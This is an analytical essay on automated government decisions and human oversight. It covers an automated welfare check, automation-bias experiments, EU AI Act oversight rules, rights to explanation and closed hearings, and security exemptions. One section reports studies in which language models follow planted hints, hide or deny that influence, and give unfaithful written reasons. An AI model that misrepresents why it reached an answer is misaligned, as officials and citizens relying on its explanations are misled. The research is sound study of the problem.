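Under the last part of the proportionality test, the gain in security from a restriction must be worth the harm it does. A legislature has to decide in general how much freedom to give up for how much safety, and an official then has to decide whether that general answer is right for a particular citizen.

The EU's limits on delegation reserve much of the general decision-making for the legislature. According to *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025), the legislature must itself decide the basis for serious interferences with fundamental rights, such as the powers of coast guards to restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea. Palumbo is concerned that recent EU laws leave such choices to technology companies and the European Commission, but the same reasoning applies when an engineer sets the threshold of a system that rates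 citizens.

In the screening example, the assumed settings lead the state to flag 1,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. If a flag means losing a passport, choosing those settings means accepting that 1,000 harmless people will lose their passports for each dangerous person who does. Many members of parliament would reject that ratio if they had to vote on it. Parliament could instead set a limit in law, for example that a flag which is right less than half the time may lead to an interview but nothing worse.

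No statute can decide in advance whether the usual answer is wrong for a particular person. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the criteria for screening passengers to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. This helps if the exonerating fact is evidence that the person is harmless. But the harm to the citizen depends on other facts, such as whether her employer would keep her job open, which are almost no evidence of how dangerous she is. Somebody has to ask her about them. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that in the Dutch benefits affair, minor discrepancies or signs of risk led to severe sanctions without an adequate assessment of the individual.

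### A burial payment counted as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults who have almost no money. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the social security agency approved 8.3 million. To check whether applicants were poor enough, the agency compared their names with government databases and had banks check how much money the applicants' accounts had received that month. It excluded anyone who had received more than R624.

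The agency stopped Buhle Sibya's grant in January 2023, after she had received it for almost two years. According to Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026), her only other money had been R1,000 towards her mother's burial, which the bank check counted as income. The rules barred new evidence on appeal, so she could not have corrected the mistake by sending in the funeral bill.

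In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa struck down both kinds of check. He held that income means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, so a single payment for a burial does not count. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not keep them up to date. The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income for a programme of this size, and argued that people could appeal against mistakes. But the government had already conceded that the appeal procedure was too narrow. Twala found the fully automated bank check unfair, unreasonable and contrary to the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

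The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. The organisations that brought the case relied on a 2021 report suggesting that the grant system falsely rejected 35% of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in the appeal they cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of applicants' appeals had failed. That failure rate is much weaker evidence that most appeals were hopeless if applicants may not submit the evidence that would prove them right.

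The judgment only partly supports the argument from reach. The agency applied fixed rules, so the case does not show how a court would treat a learned system that distinguished burial money from wages. Twala also found that the government used the checks to keep down the number of recipients and save money, which would have been unlawful with human clerks too. He did not want to leave everything to officials either, and objected that they had no proper rules for resolving conflicts between the two checks.

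Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments must monitor whether they comply with the constitution. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) compared several countries inside and outside the EU and found none with a fundamental objection to automated decisions, although they share safeguards such as proportionality and human supervision. In Sibya's case, the bank check may have been accurate about the amount that entered her account, but it went wrong because the system did not factor in why the money was there.

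The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Twala's order is suspended in the meantime. The agency has contracts with six banks to keep checking applicants' accounts until the end of July 2027, two and a half years after he found the practice unconstitutional.

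## Whether human review settles the matter

Governments often defend delegation by arguing that a person still decides because an official checks the system's output. The Canadian directive and the Ukrainian guidance both rely on an official for serious decisions, and the EU judges upheld passenger screening partly because people check the matches. If this defence is sound, governments delegate very little at the third stage of the passport example, in which the system decides and an official reviews the decision.

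The appeal to human review assumes that the official has enough time to study the citizen's file, access to more of it than the system's summary, and the skill to spot a mistake. It also assumes that the official is free to disagree, in practice as well as on paper. An official who lets a suspect keep her passport against the system's advice will have to justify that decision if the suspect joins an armed group, while one who follows the advice can point to it. The official must also not be too inclined to accept the system's answer.

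Review can fail for lack of time even without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in Los Angeles in which a company that buys unpaid debts sues someone who never responds. The court may rule for the company by default, but its staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case for files that average 55 pages, or less than five seconds a page. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough that it should have refused them.

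### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system more than its reliability warrants. People who have it follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it, an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the system is better. Both have cost lives. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews whose established practice was to default to the automated settings shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the correct identification that their combat system had given them, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

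*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is still the largest experiment on this question in a security setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's and practised on five images. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after they had answered, an AI system or a human analyst offered advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer on the AI's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

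However, changing one's answer can be reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know more. To find out whether people trust a system too much, researchers have to look separately at how they respond to good and bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. If we count only the rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians 18%. But cadets were no better at accepting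 correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them.

The cadets' training may explain why they resisted bad advice, but the study cannot prove this because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. They did much better in the practice rounds, which the researchers tried to adjust for, and they took the survey three years later. The result still suggests that training ministry officials to distrust the system's mistakes may not teach them to accept its corrections.

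### Doctors and language models

An AI that identifies aircraft gives a one-word answer, but a language model also gives reasons, and a plausible explanation may be harder to resist. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 doctors to diagnose six invented patients and let them consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free suggestions, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Nobody had to use the suggestions, but about 70% did, NEJM Clinician reports.

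An AI system's good record can make human reviewers worse at catching its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced ones it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The effect may not be as large in hospitals, because a real product with so many errors would soon lose its users' trust. Still, earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one. An official who has watched the passport system get every case right for a year is therefore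 poorly prepared to catch its first mistake.

Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave some deliberately wrong suggestions. Half the doctors saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. However, the three rating models may catch planted errors but miss errors they would make themselves.

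### Officials and judges

The results are better when checking the system's answer is easier than working it out. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that uses a language model to say whether a case meets each legal requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. In a test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided. The students had up to ten minutes per case, and nobody yet knows how court staff with four minutes would do.

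The largest trial with real judges is also encouraging, although it did not directly test whether they catch errors. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general technology course, and the third received only the general course. The specific training led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take work to verify, and to use the assistant more to improve their own text. At the median level of exposure, giving judges the assistant with this training increased the number of cases a district resolved each year by 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals are a rough measure of quality, because people appeal only if they suspect something is wrong, and the father in the Ramat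 Gan case needed a lawyer to discover that the circular did not exist.

Judges seem to have the opposite problem with risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence in existing research that judges rely on the scores too much. Judges often override them, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. These overrides are reassuring only if they improve decisions, and in the mid-Atlantic study of pretrial release, most judges made the results worse by overriding the scores.

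Reviewers may also share the system's faults. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a system that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were as likely to follow it as others were to follow a fair system. Participants did not follow the AI blindly. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, they agreed with it in 55% of cases, compared with about half if they had chosen at random. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An official who suspects that the ministry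 wants more cancellations may likewise put the ministry's wishes before their own view of what is fair.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer who corrects some errors can still increase the total. Suppose, for illustration, that a system errs in 5% of cases, and that the official who reviews its output corrects 30% of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors. The official corrects 15 of them, leaving 35, but adds 19 by overturning correct outputs. The total is then 54 errors, compared with 50 without review.

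Review adds 19 errors, so it reduces the total only if the official catches more than 19 of the system's 50 errors, or 38%. In general, if the system's error rate is *e* and the official wrongly overturns a share *w* of correct outputs, the official must catch more than a share *w*(1 − *e*)/*e* of the system's errors. The table keeps *w* at 2% and varies *e*.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Share of errors the official must catch |
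|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 18 | more than 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | more than 38% |
| 2% | 20 | 19.6 | more than 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 19.8 | impossible |

If the system errs in only 1% of cases, even an official who catches every error increases the total number of errors if they overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones. As the system improves, officials might overturn fewer correct outputs, but they would probably also look less carefully and catch fewer errors. A ministry therefore cannot assume that a review designed for a mediocre system will still help once the system is good.

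The totals also don't show which kind of error the official makes. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are proposed cancellations, and 50 of them concern harmless people. The official lets 15 harmless people and 19 dangerous people keep their passports. The ministry could defend this review as a choice to protect citizens even though it weakens security somewhat, but not as quality control, because the official adds more errors than he or she corrects.

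### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He says people cannot reliably do the job such laws give them, yet the requirement reassures legislators and the public. Agencies therefore adopt flawed systems that would otherwise meet more resistance, and if something goes wrong, they can avoid responsibility by saying that a human was in charge. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

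The newer experiments weaken Green's first premise, because the law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes, but not his point about evidence. Worledge and colleagues know that review helped because they compared people with and without the assistant, and few agencies make this comparison.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, are more hopeful, though they agree that legislators often add a human carelessly. Legislators who see that an algorithm lacks some human ability tend to insert a person to supply it. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers used to draw up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together form a new system with its own problems, such as boredom, haste and confusion about who is responsible for what. Their remedy is to regulate that combined system and decide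 what the human is there for, which might be to correct errors, slow the process down, answer for the result, or give the affected person someone to talk to.

How human review should be designed depends on its purpose. An official who is there to correct errors needs the whole file and plenty of time, while one who is there to hear the citizen needs to meet her. An official who signs 200 letters a day can do neither job. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly recommends designing institutions so that officials have to use their judgement.

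Green's critique and this reply are compatible. Agencies can design reviewers' roles well, as the Los Angeles assistant suggests, but a law that only requires a human reviewer gives them little reason to make the effort.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act tries to specify what a reviewer must be able to do. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

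If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the ministry decides how many files each official must clear each week. Another article requires the ministry to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

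*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that regulators could test compliance with methods ranging from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether anyone would press the software's stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

The rules will not apply to high-risk systems in fields such as policing and border control until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to another online edition of *Article 14*. The Act also exempts systems that states use exclusively for defence or national security, so the ministry in the passport example might never have to comply.

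### How to tell whether review works

The experiments suggest several ways to make review more than a formality. Officials should study the file and record a provisional view before they see the system's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The same research found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. In the passport case, the system should therefore link each claim to a page of the file. The official still has to read the rest of the file, because the links will not reveal that the summary left out the aunt. Officials also need to know that they will not be penalised for reasonable disagreement.

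The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so a ministry cannot assume that findings about doctors or cadets apply to its own officials and has to measure them directly. Review time is the easiest thing to measure. In the Los Angeles study, trained research assistants needed about 14 minutes to apply the full checklist to a case, so a four-minute review must leave something out. If a careful reader needs 40 minutes for a passport file and half the approvals take less than 90 seconds, most of the officials giving those fast approvals are not reading the files.

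Override rates are harder to interpret. A rate near zero is a warning sign, especially if it stays there for unusual cases or after an update that changes the system's behaviour. A higher rate is only weak evidence of careful review, because officials may be overturning correct outputs. In the worked example, the official overturns 34 outputs in 1,000, and 19 of those decisions are mistakes. The ministry should have someone else examine a sample of the cases the official overturned and a sample of those the official left alone. If officials have recorded their provisional views, the ministry can also check how often they abandon a correct view after seeing a wrong recommendation.

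The most direct test is to plant errors among the real cases and count how many the officials catch, without letting any planted decision take effect. With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the ministry would need several hundred to distinguish 30% from 38%, the rate at which review starts to help. Because there are so few real passport cases, the ministry would have to invent files that its officials could not tell from real ones.

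## Reasons, challenge and secrecy in state-security decisions

An official who reviews a decision works mainly from the file. The citizen in the passport example may know what the file leaves out, for instance that she made her second trip to take insulin to her aunt, but she will not think to mention this unless the ministry tells her that the trip counted against her. Contestation, meaning her chance to learn the reasons, answer them and have the decision overturned, can therefore expose mistakes that nobody inside the ministry would find. She has a claim to reasons even if the ministry made no mistake, because the state is taking away a freedom that is hers by right, and without reasons she cannot tell whether the restriction is justified or arbitrary.

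### What counts as a reason

English law has no general duty to give reasons for official decisions, but courts often require them when a lot is at stake. In *Everett*, a 1988 passport case, the Court of Appeal thought the minister should normally tell an applicant why he was refusing a passport and offer to consider any exceptional circumstances. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires reasons for written decisions, including the considerations behind any use of discretion. Authorities may omit reasons from automated decisions if the circumstances do not call for them. This exception may be suitable for a broadcasting-fee notice, but it is hardly suitable for a decision to withdraw a passport.

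A reason is a consideration that supports the decision under the law. Suppose the ministry writes that the citizen messaged a man, who later joined the armed group, to ask how he had crossed the border. She can deny sending the message, explain what she meant, or argue that one question is too little to justify six months without a passport. Now suppose the ministry writes instead that a model trained on 4,000 past files gave her a danger score of 0.74, and that the threshold is 0.70. This may accurately describe how the software works, and an expert could use it to question whether the 4,000 files were representative. But she has nothing to answer, because the ministry has not told her what it thinks she did or fears she will do.

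The reason a ministry gives must be the one on which it acted. If a minister cancels a woman's passport because she criticised the government, and officials later find messages that might have justified the cancellation, those messages still do not explain it. A court could quash the decision because the minister used the power for an improper purpose. A person's stated reason can differ from the real one through dishonesty or self-deception, but with software the two can differ even when nobody involved is dishonest.

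### The EU standard for explaining automated decisions

In Case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers so that she could check the result.

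The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company must explain even a complex system, but it cannot do so by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency gave CK one result and the operator another, it also had to explain the difference.

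Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that the company must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also held that an Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of access was incompatible with the GDPR, because the regulator or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

Like the ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores, this ruling would not bind the ministry in a national-security case, but its standard is useful for judging what the ministry tells the citizen. Suppose her score would have been 0.62 without the second trip. The ministry could then tell her that she would have kept her passport if she had gone only once, and she could respond by explaining about the insulin.

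Such an explanation can also mislead. Her score might fall from 0.74 to 0.71 if either the second trip or the messages were removed, but to 0.45 if both were. A ministry that removed one item at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they were the reason she was denied the passport. With 20 items in the file, there are 190 pairs to test and more than a million possible combinations. Software can run many of these tests, but somebody has to choose which results to tell her. She would still not know why a second trip suggests danger. If the only answer is that people with two trips joined armed groups more often in past files, she can object that those people may not have had aunts there.

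### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps that ends in the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat these steps as a sufficient explanation without further checks, even though reasons written in ordinary sentences seem to avoid the difficulty above. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that made an important difference to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. A faithful explanation may leave out minor calculations.

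Several experiments add something irrelevant to a question and then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In an early experiment, researchers rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned it. In another experiment, researchers slipped a hint at the answer into the question. Models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models even denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers.

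Researchers have also compared a model's explanation with its internal activity, using a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and produced spurious arithmetic that ended in 4. In the same way, if an official mentions that the security service favours cancellation, a model may write a persuasive legal case for cancelling without revealing that it reached this conclusion because of the remark. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) summarises research showing that models frequently give in to a user's mistaken premise and then write a plausible justification for it.

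These results have limits. The percentages come from models of early 2025, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that tests with hints can overstate the problem. Faithfulness also depends on the model and the task, according to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026). In one method described there, the model translates a question into program code and a computer runs it, so the code is the procedure that produced the answer. This could work for the ground about unpaid debts to the state. For the "undesirable activities" ground, the code would have to contain somebody's definition of undesirable, which is what the citizen would want to dispute.

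Officials rationalise too, so it would be unfair to require perfectly accurate explanations only from software. How much a model's unfaithful explanation matters depends on who makes the decision. If an official reads the messages, concludes that they justify cancellation and would defend that conclusion in court, the reasons in the letter are the official's own, even if a model drafted them, and how the model produced the draft matters less. At the fourth stage nobody has considered the case, so the model's text is the only account of the decision, and it may be false.

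A ministry can test that account by running the system again with the messages removed from the file. If the letter says the messages were decisive but the outcome stays the same without them, her lawyer would want to know whether the letter is wrong or something else in the file was enough by itself.

### Closed hearings and the minimum a person must learn

In state-security cases, the ministry may know its reasons and still refuse to disclose them. A foreign intelligence service may stop sending tips if its material appears in open court. Telling a real recruit which messages gave him away would help the rest of his group avoid detection, and explaining how different data would have changed the result would help them even more.

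Closed hearings are a compromise in which the judge and the government's lawyers examine the secret evidence while the person challenging the decision and her own lawyers stay outside. In Britain, a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents her interests there. Once special advocates have seen the secret material, they generally need permission to discuss the case with her. Without it, they can still point out contradictions in the evidence, but they cannot ask her whether a suspicious trip had an innocent explanation.

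For this reason, courts have sometimes required a minimum of disclosure. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreigners detained as suspected terrorists, the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocate effectively. Allegations of meetings with named suspects at particular times and places were specific enough. The government had told one detainee that large sums had moved through his bank account and another that he had helped raise money through fraud, but in both cases it kept secret the evidence that supposedly linked the money to terrorism. The court found this disclosure insufficient because the detainees needed to answer the alleged link. The citizen would face the same problem if the ministry told her about the trips but kept secret why it thought they were connected to the fighting.

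Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same minimum to control orders, which confined terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the Strasbourg court's ruling, which he thought wrong and likely to damage Britain's defences against terrorism. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *ZZ* (2013), ruling that when Britain refused a man entry, it had to tell him the essence of the grounds, though not necessarily the evidence. The minimum may not apply when less is at stake. In *Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not require it for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. Cancelling a passport falls between house confinement and loss of a clearance in severity, so how much disclosure a British court would require is open to argument. The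 citizen's case for disclosure becomes stronger the longer the cancellation lasts.

These rules assume that the government has a specific allegation and is withholding it. If the secret case against her is mainly a danger score, the ministry could disclose its essence by telling her that she resembles people who joined armed groups. She would then know everything the ministry knows but still be unable to answer it. The special advocate would do little better without an expert and permission to run the system on altered versions of her file.

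Software may also come to influence what counts as secret. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the US Defense Department wants AI to help it classify and declassify information. The department regards its outdated procedures as a danger to its mission. Using AI could lead to the release of documents that never needed protection. But if software marks the foreign tip as secret and no official checks the marking, the software also helps determine what the citizen can find out.

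### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks describes the larger problem with security agencies using AI. Outsiders cannot see the agencies' decisions because the agencies classify so much of what they do. The agencies may not fully understand those decisions themselves, because even an AI system's programmers often cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation.

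Agency lawyers matter especially here because few disputes over security operations reach a court. *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, explains why AI weakens their position. Lawyers can ask a policymaker what she took into account, but finding out which factors an algorithm uses is harder. They may be unable to tell whether a contractor trained it on data that the government collected without a necessary warrant. Some of their influence also passes to engineers, who decide which outcomes the system should favour. Even without modern AI, the office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervises them.

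Congress has long found technically complex secret programmes hard to follow. Its members may not know whether analysts used AI for an important intelligence report, and so may not know which failures to investigate. Judges see few cases about such programmes, have little technical experience and tend to defer to the executive. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, face similar obstacles.

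Some kinds of oversight are no harder when a system is opaque. An inspector can run the system on a thousand altered files to see whether it treats people with foreign relatives more harshly, a test that is impossible with a human analyst. But Deeks's worry is justified if the inspector lacks access to the system, suitable files or the skill to design the test.

Most of her remedies involve Congress. She wants a statute on high-risk security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert operations, that would require reports to Congress and notice of certain decisions. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, an expert oversight board, and a process for several agencies to review high-risk tools together. She thinks the executive should publicly explain why it uses AI and how it tests these tools. She hopes that foreign allies, state governments and technology companies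 will also act as checks, since they have information or expertise that the federal government needs.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, accepts this diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. Covert operations are separate, reportable events, whereas an AI system may run continuously in the background, so Congress would have to define which of its outputs require a notice. Legislators might also lack the expertise to judge what they received, and public explanations could turn out to be boilerplate. Patel expects little restraint from technology companies, which promote AI as essential to national security and warn against regulation. She is also unsure that the secret court for foreign-intelligence surveillance would ask about training data and error rates unless Congress made the government supply them.

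Patel would give the internal watchdogs guaranteed staff and a direct channel to congressional committees. She would also have agencies publish summaries of their high-impact AI systems and redacted court rulings on AI surveillance. Earlier releases of such rulings revealed programmes that the government had long kept hidden, which suggests it can disclose more than it usually admits. Her concern about staff is realistic. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), congressional auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

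Almost all of these proposals are for overseeing systems and programmes. Such oversight is worth having because an inspector who sees thousands of outcomes can notice a pattern that no single claimant could, but it would not tell the citizen why she lost her passport.

### Security exemptions in AI law

The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a company uses them. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a supplier that sells the same passport software for ordinary debt cases and for security cases has to comply with the Act, although the security service's own use can remain exempt.

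The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

There is a reasonable case for exemptions like these. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU has limited authority to regulate it. Public registers of security systems would help hostile states and terrorists evade those systems. An exemption from an AI law also leaves the constitution, human-rights treaties and intelligence legislation in force, so it does not permit a minister to cancel a passport without grounds.

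Most of this remaining law does not specifically require anyone to test software, record its errors or train the people who use it. Governments also have some freedom to decide what they call national security, and the people affected are often the least able to find out what happened. Secrecy is a much better reason to exempt a security service from publicity than from testing, because the service can test its software in secret and show the results to inspectors with clearance.

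The United States tried this in October 2024, when President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or letting AI make the final determination in an asylum case. It presumed a use to be high-impact if the system significantly influenced whether officials classed someone as a suspected terrorist, and if this could affect the person's liberty or constitutional rights. The passport system would fit this description.

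Agencies had to assess the risks of such systems, test them under realistic conditions, guard against automation bias and make particular people accountable. Chief AI officers could waive these safeguards for a year at a time, and the agencies had to publish how many waivers they granted. But the framework created no rights enforceable in court. Agencies had to notify their own employees when AI contributed to an adverse decision about their jobs, and offer them a human appeal where practicable, but they did not have to do either for a citizen whom software helped to label a terrorist.

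On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, little more than a year and a half after Biden issued them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, but it creates no enforceable rights. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the old rules burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single suppliers. Officials had until early September to issue a new policy on security AI that was consistent with the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. There seems to be no public report that they have done so, and a further annex is classified.

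Critics and defenders disagree about how much has changed. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, dismisses the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a joint commentary by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz finds more continuity than change but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy, while Nguyen defends the policy's combination of speed and testing. Both see a role for Congress, and Nguyen wants it to write the main safeguards into law. The short life of the 2024 framework supports him, since it shows how easily a president can withdraw a predecessor's memorandum.

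Individual agencies have rules too. The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive covers its intelligence units and bars officials from relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or refusals of benefits. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The officer must document the grounds, but Bowman points out that the waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date. Waivers under the 2024 framework expired after a year unless renewed, and they applied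 to safeguards, not prohibitions.

### What the citizen could contest

In Britain the citizen could ask the ministry to reconsider and then seek judicial review in the High Court, which can hold closed hearings in such cases. She could also complain about the security service to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which often sits in private. The outcome she could get depends on which part of the decision she disputes.

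| What she disputes | What she has to know first | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as whether she sent a message | The specific allegation | The ministry, then the court |
| The inference that her trips point to the armed group | That the trips counted against her, and why | The court, probably with deference to the ministry's forecast |
| The balance between security and her job | How long she will be without a passport | The ministry, then the court |
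| The reliability of the system | That the ministry used one, and how often it is wrong | A special advocate or judge with expert help, or an inspector |

The woman in the passport example can argue about the balance even if the ministry keeps all its evidence secret, because she knows more about her job than anyone in the ministry does. But somebody has to read her argument and be able to act on it. At the first three stages that could be an official, if one has time. At the fourth stage she might be writing to the same system that took her passport.

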